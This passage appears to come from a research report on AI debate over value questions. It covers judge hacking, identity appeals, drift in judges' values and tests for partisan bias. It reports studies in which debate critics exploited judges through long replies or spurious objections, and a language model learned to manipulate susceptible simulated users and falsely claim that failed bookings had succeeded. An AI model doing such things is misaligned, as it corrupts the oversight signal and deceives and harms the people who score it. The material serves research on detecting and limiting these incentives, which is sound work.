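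This is evidence that an opponent can hold manipulation in check. In early runs, however, the critic had no length limit. Its replies grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic soon won almost every debate. The two roles were not equally good at exploiting the judge, so their efforts did not cancel. The team stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and thinks that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

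Instructions made little difference. The team told some critics to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, and told others to make the strongest case against Alice. By the end of training, both groups behaved in the same adversarial way because the reward outweighed the instructions. If identity appeals still win debates, an organiser who only tells debaters to avoid them should expect debaters to use them anyway.

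Escalation did not always make the outcome worse. When the team weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed often and the judge was easily swayed. Giving Alice a turn to reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, although her replies became more aggressive. The judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics after seeing both sides' arguments, which suggests that a heated exchange can still help when the judge has something to check.

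Wells and colleagues got a less favourable result from a similar experiment in 2026. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind team notes that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training, and thinks this is why they handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning. Neither experiment covered value questions. The DeepMind team expects that a model judge would find it harder to separate persuasion from sound reasoning on such questions, since no calculation can show that an identity appeal is irrelevant.

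### Testing and reducing the incentive

An organiser can test for cancellation by making four versions of the same debate: one with both debaters' identity appeals, one with only Alice's, one with only Bob's and one with neither. Different judges from each political camp read each version, and half of them read Bob's side first. The organiser then compares the version with both appeals to the version with neither, separately for each camp. If the appeals move conservative judges towards one debater and progressive judges towards the other, they have failed to cancel, even if the overall result is unchanged. An organiser who reports only a mixed jury's total vote can therefore miss the problem.

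This test can't detect reasons that the debaters never gave, because deleting Bob's appeal from a transcript doesn't restore the argument he would have made instead. To measure that loss, the organiser needs to run new debates in which debaters aren't rewarded for identity appeals, then compare the number of relevant reasons and checkable facts in the old and new debates.

About 130 judges for each one-sided version are enough to show that appeals work, given an effect of 8.6 points, a 5% significance level and 80% power. Showing that two opposing appeals cancel out takes about 770 judges for each version in each camp, which is enough to estimate the difference between "both" and "neither" to within 5 points either way. A study of that size is only realistic for a large training project, or for an organiser who uses model judges first and checks the most worrying results with people.

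The overall win rate during training doesn't show whether debaters are improving their arguments or their identity appeals, because two copies of the same model will each win about half their debates either way. The DeepMind team addressed a similar problem by having later versions of each player compete against earlier ones. An organiser could have debates between later and earlier versions judged twice, once from the original transcripts and once with identity appeals removed. If the later version wins 65% of the original debates but only 52% of the redacted ones, it mostly learned to appeal to identity.

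The organiser can also make appeals unprofitable. Suppose a redactor removes a share *q* of the appeals before the judge reads the debate, and the words spent on an appeal would have added *s* points to the debater's chance of winning if spent on reasons. An appeal then gains

8.6 × (1 − *q*) − *s*

points on average. Redaction alone never makes this negative, so debaters keep some incentive to appeal. But if the redactor catches 80% of appeals, the gain before counting the lost words is only 1.7 points. Appeals stop paying once the same words would earn 2 points as reasons. Tight word limits help because they make each word more valuable, though the DeepMind team found that they also stop a critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

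The redactor must recognise appeals from both sides equally well. If it catches progressive phrases but misses conservative ones, or the reverse, it turns two opposing appeals into one unanswered appeal. In the first version of the game, that lowers one debater's chance of winning from 50% to 41.4%, so a lopsided redactor can be worse than having no redactor.

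## Monitoring judges' values during long-running debate training

An appeal to a judge's identity can affect them long after the debate ends. Training may involve thousands of debates, and if judges' values gradually change during that time, their later verdicts will reward different arguments. Neither win rates nor accuracy will reveal this value drift. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a correct verdict doesn't show how else a transcript affected the judge.

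Irving and colleagues argued that debaters could not profit from carrying information from one debate to the next. Because each debate is zero-sum, optimal play guarantees Alice a certain chance of winning, say 50%, whatever Bob does. She can play that way every time, so nothing Bob remembers from earlier debates can push her below 50%. Bob has the same kind of guarantee, so neither loses anything by treating each debate as a separate game.

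The argument assumes a judge who doesn't change. This was true of the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which the researchers used a fixed classifier as the judge. But if something Bob says on Monday leaves a human judge caring more about loyalty, Alice's guarantee on Tuesday may be only 49%. Game theorists call a series of debates in which each round can alter the conditions of the next a stochastic game. It can still be zero-sum, but a debater's best strategy may now involve giving up a little in one debate for a better position in later ones.

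### When changing the judge pays

Suppose Bob can spend part of a debate praising loyalty in general. This lowers his chance of winning that debate by 2 percentage points, but raises it by half a point in every later debate in which he argues for the side that appeals to loyalty. When he argues for the other side, the same change costs him half a point. His total gain over *n* later debates before the same judge is

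*n* × *g* × (2*r* − 1) − *c*

where *c* is the cost today (2 points), *g* is the later benefit (0.5 points) and *r* is the probability that he argues for loyalty in a later debate.

| How the organiser assigns sides | *r* | Later debates needed before it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bob always argues for loyalty | 1 | More than 4 |
| Bob argues for loyalty 60% of the time | 0.6 | More than 20 |
| A fair coin toss before each debate | 0.5 | It never pays |

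Assigning sides at random removes this incentive and takes almost no effort, but the organiser has to toss a coin before every debate. If she tosses it once and keeps the sides for the next 50 debates, Bob can still benefit during those debates.

Assigning sides at random doesn't help if the debaters share an interest. If each debater also earns a bonus when the judge rates the debate highly, both gain from a judge who is easier to please, whichever side they argue, and the game is no longer zero-sum. The organiser can avoid this by rewarding debaters only for the verdict. A debater may also gain on either side by changing which kinds of argument the judge likes. If Bob tells better stories than Alice, he benefits from a judge who has learned to prefer stories to statistics. Two copies of one model tell stories equally well, so this matters mainly when developers have different models or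 versions debate each other.

Judges' values can also drift when no debater gains from it. Suppose arguments from care win slightly more often than arguments from loyalty. Debaters on both sides will learn to argue from care, and judges will spend months hearing every policy described in terms of suffering. If this leads judges to give care more weight, the next round of training will reward those arguments even more. The same could happen with loyalty. Assigning sides at random does not prevent this drift, so the organiser needs to monitor the judges even if she has removed every incentive to change them.

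### Incentives to change the people who give the scores

Much of the research on this problem began with recommender systems. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system rewarded for predicting what users will click can either improve its predictions or make its users more predictable. Developers might expect a system that considers only its immediate reward not to change its users, since the benefit comes later.

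Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game. In each round, a learner could defect, which added half a point to its reward in that round, or cooperate, which added a full point to its reward in the next. A learner that considers only the current round should defect, and the standard baseline algorithm did. They then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often cooperated, because the outer loop favoured those whose earlier cooperation had raised their current reward.

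Debate developers could create an outer loop like this unintentionally. Suppose they train several versions of a debater, each with its own group of judges, and after a month keep the version that wins most often against a standard opponent. That version may be the one that argues best, or the one that has changed its judges the most.

In a simulation of news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop made recommenders more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. So a developer who finds no drift with a weak debater can't assume that a stronger one will be safe.

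In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user who dislikes them. It loses 100 points for the first one, but seeing it changes the user, who then awards 100 points for each one after that. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore gains by influencing him. A system that plans only one step ahead can still gain from influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, wins a click right away and loses the user's trust later. Rewarding debaters for single verdicts therefore doesn't eliminate the incentive to change judges' values.

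Language models have also learned to influence the source of their rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, on approval from simulated users. It learned to encourage harmful habits when users rewarded this, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In one experiment, where only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and manipulated them while treating the others properly. Further safety training and filtering by other models helped in some cases, but in others led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

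This result is old, comes from a small model and simulated people, and concerns users' approval rather than lasting changes in their values. Its main lesson for monitoring is that an average can hide harm to a few people. If debaters moved 2% of judges by one standard deviation, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations.

Researchers have since proposed ways to limit such influence. An early attempt, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), predicted before deployment how a recommender would change users' preferences, and penalised it for departing from changes that the designers considered safe. Penalised systems stayed closer to the safe changes, but the paper acknowledges that there is no ground truth for human preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposed limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both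 in one step and in total, relative to what would have happened under a baseline. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites an argument by Kanwal and Tran that alignment research should focus on how AI systems affect the long-term formation of values.

### Can conversations with AI change moral values?

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person (deontology), and the other from what produces the most well-being (utilitarianism). The researchers measured people's moral inclinations with 20 dilemmas. In ten of them, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the harm outweighs the benefit, so both principles reject the act. Comparing a person's answers across the two sets gives a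 separate score for each inclination.

In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, chosen at random, before answering again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more. The table gives average scores for the inclination that each version promoted:

| | Before | Straight after discussion | Two weeks later |
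|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based inclination, after talking to the rule-based version | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian inclination, after talking to the utilitarian version | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

After two weeks, people had kept 72% of the rule-based shift and 81% of the utilitarian one. The two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and 0.73 in utilitarian inclination. These effects are large, but they followed substantial exposure, since people exchanged messages with the model about 49 times on average.

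This experiment had no group that answered without AI, but a second experiment, with 274 Americans, did. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based version scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rule-based inclination, and people who talked to the utilitarian version scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the conversations hadn't covered. The researchers estimated that the increase in rule-based inclination made people less willing to vote for each of the 11, including abortion rights and gun restrictions as well as the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. The increase in utilitarian inclination had no clear effect. The policy estimates are weaker evidence than the scores because they depend on a statistical model of how the change in inclination affected willingness to vote for the policies.

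Both experiments probably overstate how much debate would change judges' values, because the model argued for one principle throughout, whereas a debate judge also hears an opponent. In the first experiment, people also answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusions about those cases without changing their values more generally. 34 of the original 160 participants dropped out. But a judge in a long training project could hear far more arguments than these participants did.

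Other research suggests that moral views are harder to change. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues reported that reasons rarely lead people to revise their moral decisions. Lyu and colleagues cite this as grounds for doubting that AI would have much effect. But the findings are compatible. Someone who keeps her answers to 17 of 20 dilemmas and changes the other three in the same direction has mostly resisted persuasion, though her values may still have drifted. Organisers should therefore take drift seriously, but expect it to be slower than in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

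### Drift in people and drift in the simulated judge

People's moral answers also vary when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder ones.

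Random changes like these can look like drift. Suppose 70% of judges favour residents in a question about shelter beds, but judges carelessly give the answer opposite to their own view 6% of the time. The organiser will measure 67.6% support for residents. If fatigue raises the error rate to 20%, she will measure 62%. Support appears to have fallen by more than 5 points, although nobody's values have changed.

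Some of the changes Keswani and colleagues found were gradual, with many participants relying on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. An organiser therefore needs to compare her judges with people who have done a similar amount of judging.

The simulated judge, which predicts human verdicts, can also become less accurate. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each person's choices, and for the people whose answers were least stable, the models usually became less accurate as time passed after training. Retraining the simulated judge on recent verdicts would restore its agreement with the human judges, but if their values have drifted, the simulated judge would also copy the drift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*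 calls a related problem reward lock-in. Regular retraining may not correct the AI's influence on people, because those who have already changed will confirm their new preferences.

To find out what has changed, the organiser needs a control panel of people who haven't judged debates on value questions. She also needs a fixed set of old debates to be judged again by the simulated judge, the working judges and some of the control panel. The control panel members who judge these debates should then leave the panel, since they have heard the arguments.

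| What has changed | Working judges' values compared with the control panel's | Simulated judge's agreement with working judges on old debates | Simulated judge's agreement with the control panel on old debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working judges' values | Different | Falls | Holds |
| The simulated judge | Similar | Falls | Falls |
| Working judges' values, followed by retraining on their verdicts | Different | Holds | Falls |
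| Values in society as a whole | Similar, but both have moved | Falls | Falls |
| Only the debaters' arguments | Similar | Holds | Holds |

In the last case, the simulated judge still agrees with people about old debates but may disagree with them about new ones, because the debaters have found arguments that work only on the model. The third row is the easiest to miss, because an organiser who checks only whether the simulated judge agrees with the working judges would see nothing wrong.

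### A monitoring plan

The organiser first chooses a fixed set of anchor questions, which she asks every judge before their first debate and at regular intervals afterwards. They should involve the same values as the debates but different subjects. For example, if the debates are about shelter beds, an anchor question could be whether to lend snowploughs to a poorer town. She should include some questions that most people find easy and some that divide people, and balance the set so that drift to the left is as easy to detect as drift to the right. She can ask a few questions twice in a session to measure how much answers vary by chance. Keswani and colleagues also changed the order of the questions and of the details within them, which makes it harder for people to repeat answers from memory. Developers should never use the anchor questions in training.

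The control panel answers the same questions on the same schedule as the working judges. The organiser should recruit everyone together and randomly assign them to the panel or to judging. Panel members can judge factual debates, such as which of two summaries of a document is accurate, so that they become as tired and practised as the working judges. Any difference that develops between the groups is then probably due to the debates about values. Comparing the groups measures how far those debates have moved people, but not which group has the better values. The organiser should also replace some panel members each year with people from the current population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that a system tied to old preferences gradually stops matching society's values.

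Rotating judges limits how much any one person hears. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy called context swapping, which moved learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's investment went to another. This worked well in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. It may work even less well in self-play, because the debater that benefits from a changed judge is another copy of the same model. Replacing judges with new ones after a set number of debates is safer than moving the same judges around.

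Finally, the organiser should ask judges the anchor questions again after they stop judging, for example two weeks and three months later. Lyu and colleagues' results show that two weeks is too soon to assume an effect has gone. She should also tell judges, before they agree to take part, that the work may change what they care about.

The number of judges depends on how small a drift the organiser wants to detect. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs

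*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people, where *d* is the drift in standard deviations. Taking each person's first answers into account reduces this number. The third column below assumes a correlation of 0.7 between their first and later scores. The last column shows how such a drift would change a vote that was evenly split, if opinions follow a bell curve:

| Drift | People per group | People per group, using first answers | An even split becomes |
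|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 400 | About 200 | 58% to 42% |
| 0.1 | About 1,600 | About 800 | 54% to 46% |

An effect as large as those in Lyu and colleagues' second experiment would show up with fewer than 40 people per group, so the larger groups are for detecting slow drift. To finish with 400 people per group, the organiser would need to recruit about 510 for each at the dropout rate in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment. In Keswani and colleagues' study, only a third of the participants who passed the attention checks completed at least three sessions, and at that rate she would need about 1,200.

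Checking repeatedly also produces false alarms. With 12 independent monthly checks at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one falsely indicates drift. A stricter threshold of 0.4% per check reduces this to about 5%, but raises the number of people needed to detect a drift of 0.2 from about 400 to about 690 per group. No realistic sample would detect an average drift of 0.02, so the organiser should also compare how many people in each group have changed a lot. If large changes are more common among the working judges, debaters may be influencing a vulnerable minority.

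She should decide in advance how much drift she will accept. Following *Constructive Alignment*, she could set one limit for each quarter and another for the whole project, both measured against the control panel. The limits have to be large enough to detect with her sample. With 400 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so she couldn't enforce a limit of 0.1.

If the judges exceed a limit, the organiser should stop training on their recent verdicts and go back to an earlier version of the simulated judge, which requires a record of who gave each verdict and how many debates they had judged by then. She can then look for the arguments that became more common as the judges changed, and show them to new judges. Some of the change may be reasonable, for instance if judges learned from good testimony about sleeping rough. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable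 Reward Functions* considers a strict test, which allows influence only if a person would prefer the result to having no AI system under every set of values they could come to hold, but warns that this may rule out everything except doing nothing. A more practical test is to ask new and long-serving judges whether the arguments are good reasons for the change, and to resume training on the recent verdicts only if most of each group say yes.

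## Testing whether verdicts follow reflection or political identity

Even if judges' values stay the same throughout training, an organiser still has to decide whether to trust a particular verdict, because a judge may have sided with her party instead of thinking about the question. On factual questions, researchers can count correct answers to see whether debate helps judges with strong beliefs, but value questions need indirect tests, such as changing a party label to see whether the verdict changes.

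### What experiments with an answer key found

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs. The other half were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge said whether a claim was true, such as that cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judge then spent three rounds questioning either two AI debaters or a single adviser, who argued for the correct answer half the time, and answered again. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after:

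| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 for sceptics, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). The groups differed because consultancy misled mainstream judges more. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% of mainstream judgments were still right at the end, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

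The comparison is also biased towards debate, because Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the consultancy judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful, although their initial answers were only slightly more accurate. The latest version of the paper adds 184 claims about climate, but only model judges assessed them. Debate again gave steadier results than consultancy, in which accuracy fell sharply when the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

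Carro and colleagues ran five experiments in 2026 with 507 people in total, on less familiar subjects such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject. In the main debate experiment, 92 people each judged one debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who talked to a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no reliable change. (Voting by several judges did somewhat better than single judges.)

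Among the debate judges, 19 of the 54 who started out wrong switched, compared with only 4 of the 38 who started out right. Because the judges started below 50%, guessing the second time would also have improved their accuracy, but it would have made both groups equally likely to switch. The debates therefore did seem to help judges recognise the truth, although their final accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above chance.

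Judges who talked to an adviser became more confident, going from 57 to 73 out of 100, but no more accurate. An organiser therefore shouldn't treat growing confidence as a sign of reflection. Confidence was more informative after a debate, when judges who rated theirs at 85 or higher were right 75% of the time.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. When they instructed it to hold a false one, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Debate seems to have pushed this model slightly further towards whatever belief it started with. By contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. An organiser can't assume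 that a simulated judge with political beliefs will respond to debate as a person would.

### Why success on facts may not carry over to values

Exposing false claims helps the judge less on a value question, because both sides may have accurate evidence and she still has to decide how much each reason matters.

The factual experiments also involved few appeals to identity. Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the debaters' persuasion strategies. Both models found that debaters used conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of cases but rarely tried to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories. Debaters who have less evidence to cite may use these methods more. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects partly because people's beliefs about them are weak. A judge may worry more about what her friends will think if she changes her mind about immigration than if she changes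 it about supersonic aircraft.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks how to reduce systematic human error in training, but it assumes that someone could in theory know how good an AI system's output is. Value questions have no answer key, so an organiser can only check whether the things that changed a judge's mind should have changed it.

### Swapping the party labels

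Suppose an organiser shows progressive and conservative judges a debate about opening shelter beds to newcomers. Without party labels, 55% of the progressives and 45% of the conservatives approve of the policy. She then shows similar judges the same transcript with an added line saying that the progressive party supports the policy and the conservative party opposes it. Now 80% of the progressives and 25% of the conservatives approve, so the gap has grown from 10 to 55 points.

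To find out why, she shows the transcript to a third set of judges with the parties swapped:

| Added line | Progressives who approve | Conservatives who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| Progressive party in favour | 80% | 25% | 55 |
| Conservative party in favour | 35% | 70% | −35 |

Let *d* be the part of the gap that stays the same whichever party supports the policy, and *l* the part that reverses with the label. Then

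*d* + *l* = 55 and *d* − *l* = −35

so *d* = 10 and *l* = 45. Since *d* equals the gap without labels, the judges' response to the labels explains all of the growth. If the gap had stayed at 55 after the swap, the explanation would be different. Perhaps any mention of parties leads judges to think about politics and work out from the arguments which side is theirs.

The test shows that labels changed verdicts, but not that judges were wrong to be influenced by them. Some judges may have treated their party's position as evidence about the policy, and judges with different prior beliefs can respond differently to the same evidence without being loyal to a group. The organiser can make this explanation less likely by giving everyone detailed information about the policy, so that a party's position adds little. The test also can't identify which judges followed the label, because each judge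 sees only one version. At least one label will usually be false. The organiser can avoid this by choosing a policy that members of both parties have supported. Otherwise, she can tell judges beforehand that some details may be invented and correct the false ones afterwards.

Label effects vary in size. *Labelling affects agreement with political statements of right-wing populist parties* reports an experiment in which 221 people rated their agreement with statements from the German party AfD on a scale from 1 to 5. Average agreement was 3.20 without the party's name and 2.97 with it. The name also widened the gap in agreement between the party's supporters and other people. The experiment used only one right-wing party, so it doesn't show whether a left-wing party's name would have the same effect. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, by contrast,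 labels hardly changed people's policy preferences.

The organiser needs more judges to detect a smaller increase in the gap. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, she needs about 33 judges per party per version to detect growth from 10 to 55 points, but about 760 to detect growth from 10 to 20. She should also use several transcripts, in case one has an unusual feature. Liu and colleagues spread their judges across several debates in their detective-story experiment, planning for 20 people to judge each plain debate and 5 to judge each altered one. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a favourable comparison after seeing the results.

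Label tests are easy to run on model judges. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, each under ten descriptions of the source. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. When the researchers attributed the statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed less. Agreement fell most for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, by 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese author should accept China's claim to the island.

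Newer models may behave differently, and nationality isn't the same as political party. But a developer can easily repeat the test on the judge model she uses, with party labels instead. The results won't show how people would respond. When Rahman and colleagues gave a model the background and beliefs of each human judge, its verdicts after debate matched that person's only 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

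### Why a gap alone does not prove bias

The two groups of judges may disagree because they hold different values that they have thought through. If progressives and conservatives were 55 points apart on abortion without any labels, the gap could reflect years of thought about bodily autonomy and the moral status of a fetus.

Bias can also narrow the gap between parties. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* reports experiments in which people read about a city's crime problem and chose a response. Overall, 55% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats preferred enforcement. When the report described crime as a beast, Democrats became about 12% more likely to choose enforcement and Republicans 3% less likely. The difference between the parties may be uncertain, but on these figures the metaphor brought them closer together without giving either a reason to change its view. An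 organiser who measured only the gap could mistake this change for progress.

A small gap without labels doesn't prove that judges are unbiased either. In the shelter example, some judges may have recognised which side sounded like theirs, so even the 10-point gap could partly reflect identity. Or the debate may have been too short for judges to notice where their values conflict, in which case more reflection would widen the gap.

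### Giving the other side the better advocate

The organiser can also test whether a verdict depends on who argued for it. She runs the debate twice with a stronger and a weaker debater, swapping their sides the second time, and shows each version to different judges. Suppose 65% approve of opening the beds when the stronger debater argues for it, and 40% when that debater argues against it. The average, 52.5%, is a rough estimate of support if both sides had equally good advocates, and the choice of advocate moved approval 12.5 points above or below it.

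Models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) did better on the side that matched their own earlier answers, so two copies of the same model may not argue opposing sides equally well. Swapping the copies doesn't fix this, because both lean the same way. The organiser needs a second model that gives the opposite answer when asked directly.

*Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* found that arguments written by these groups persuade readers more. If an organiser collects one argument from each political camp, the better-written one may therefore win whatever the merits of its case. The finding doesn't mean that liberal positions are more often correct.

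This test can't separate good reasons from good rhetoric. A strong advocate may persuade judges by finding a consideration that the weak one missed, and judges should respond to that. Combining the test with the label swap is more informative:

| Does the verdict change with the label? | Does it change with the advocate? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Judges have settled views, which may or may not be well considered |
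| No | Yes | Judges respond to what the debaters say, through reasons or rhetoric |
| Yes | No | Judges follow their party, and the arguments add little |
| Yes | Yes | Both the party and the debaters affect the verdict |

The third result is the most worrying, because changing the party affects the verdict but improving the arguments doesn't. The second result suggests that the organiser should look at what the stronger debater did differently.

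### Asking again after a delay

Swapping labels or advocates requires many judges, so neither test helps much with a single councillor's verdict. The organiser can instead ask her again a week later. If she was briefly angry or had one vivid example in mind the first time, she may change her verdict.

Some judges will change their verdicts by chance, as people did in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, so 15 changes among 100 judges may be ordinary inconsistency. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 8 judges change one way and 7 the other, the changes look like noise, but if 12 withdraw their approval and only 3 begin to approve, the debate probably had an effect that faded. One councillor's reversal is a reason to discuss the question again, but it doesn't show which verdict was better.

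A judge may also repeat her verdict because she wants to be consistent. In an experiment reported in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, people chose a political candidate based on trivial characteristics. The candidate then revealed a randomly assigned opinion on a controversial issue. People whose candidate held the right-wing view agreed with that view more (median score 56) than people whose candidate held the left-wing one (median score 39). The difference was smaller among Democrats and not statistically significant when the researchers analysed them separately. People seem to have adjusted their opinions to fit a choice they had already made. A judge who has publicly sided with Alice might do the same.

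To measure this effect, the organiser can have some judges read the debate but wait a week before giving a verdict. If their verdicts differ from the second verdicts of judges who answered immediately, committing to a first answer probably influenced the second. She can also add labels to this design, following *Processing political misinformation*, in which people rated statements by Donald Trump, shown with or without his name, then read a correction or confirmation and rated them again either at once or a week later. A debate version should use politicians from both parties.

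Waiting doesn't guarantee reflection. The judge may forget the arguments and remember only which side her party was on, or spend the week discussing the question with people who all agree with her. A change in her values may also outlast the delay, since Lyu and colleagues measured shifts after two weeks. AISI considers it an open question whether giving people more time to judge AI outputs helps or hurts, particularly because slower judgments mean less training data.

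### Telling judges about the tactics

The organiser can also tell judges how the debaters tried to persuade them and ask for another verdict. She might explain that Bob mentioned conservative councillors three times, or that Alice's example of a newcomer who was a veteran applied to only three people in forty. She should describe both debaters' tactics plainly and let the judges keep seeing the original reasons.

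Any suggestion of manipulation may make people doubt their verdicts, so the organiser needs a comparison group. She can tell that group something true but unimportant about the debate, such as which debater used longer sentences. Suppose 30% of judges reverse their verdicts after learning about the tactics and 10% after learning about sentence length. The information about tactics then accounts for about 20 percentage points. Detecting a difference this large takes about 60 judges in each group, at the same significance level and power.

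If a judge reverses her verdict because she no longer accepts the reason behind it, the reversal is good evidence that the verdict failed the standard of reflective endorsement. A reversal meant to punish a debater who annoyed her is weaker evidence. A debater can make an unfair remark alongside a sound argument, and a judge who rejects the argument because of the remark makes a new mistake. The organiser should therefore ask her which reasons she still accepts.

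It is harder to interpret a judge's decision to stand by her verdict. She may have good reasons, or she may still be influenced while believing that she has corrected for it. Cohen's students denied that party labels had affected them, and in Carrella and colleagues' study, warnings did not remove the advantage of targeted advertisements. The person who writes the disclosure can also influence the result by describing one side's emotional appeal as manipulation and the other's as testimony. One writer from each camp should approve the wording before anyone knows the verdict.

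### Comparing judges with a slower panel

The most demanding test is to give the question to people with more time and better information. The organiser randomly divides her recruits into ordinary judges and a panel. Panel members spend several days on the question, check the debaters' evidence, interview experts and hear from both residents and people sleeping rough. They don't learn which party supports which position. Each then votes privately, so nobody has to defend their vote to the group.

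The organiser should compare the results for each camp separately. Suppose 60% of progressives and 42% of conservatives on the panel approve of opening the beds. This 18-point gap is larger than the 10-point gap among judges who read the debate quickly without labels, so reflection may have clarified some real differences in values. But it is much smaller than the 55-point gap among judges who saw the labels, which suggests that the labels pushed both camps away from the verdicts they would reach after more thought.

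The panel's verdicts still can't be treated as correct answers, because its members may defer to a confident speaker and whoever chooses the experts can steer the panel. Using two briefing teams with different politics would help, as would publishing the material. A panel large enough to give precise results is also expensive. With 20 people from each camp, each camp's approval rate has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the figures of 60% and 42% would be compatible with no difference. A short discussion is cheaper but may achieve little. In Carro and colleagues' factual experiments, talking for 3 to 10 minutes after a debate left people's accuracy almost unchanged.

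### Does reflection give a stable standard?

These tests assume that the judge would reach a particular verdict on reflection. Critics can object that the verdict depends on how she reflects. She might approve of opening the beds if she hears from newcomers first, but disapprove if she hears first from residents on the waiting list. She could also settle on whichever view she stated first, as the candidate experiment suggests. If so, there is no single verdict she would endorse on reflection, and an organiser who chooses how she reflects partly determines the result.

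The organiser can find out how serious this problem is by having the same judges reflect in two different ways, some weeks apart and with the order varied. One could involve reading alone and the other hearing testimony. Suppose opinion is evenly divided and 80% of judges reach the same verdict both times. If some judges have firm views and the rest are as likely to go one way as the other each time, the share with firm views, *f*, satisfies

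*f* + (1 − *f*) / 2 = 0.8

which gives *f* = 0.6. About 60% of judges would then have a stable answer, and the other 40% would not. This is an upper estimate, because some people will remember their first verdict and repeat it. AISI raises a similar concern about oversight methods in general, which depend on small changes in the input not producing very different results, and says it knows of no earlier experiments that test this with people.

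A defender of the standard can reply that it can rule out some verdicts without selecting one for every judge. Suppose a conservative judge supports reserving beds only because of a remark about activists, and a progressive judge opposes it only because of a remark about bigots. If both would drop their verdicts under every reasonable method of reflection, neither verdict deserves trust. Someone has to decide which methods are reasonable, but people who disagree about shelter beds may agree that a judge should have accurate figures, hear both sides and not face pressure from her friends.

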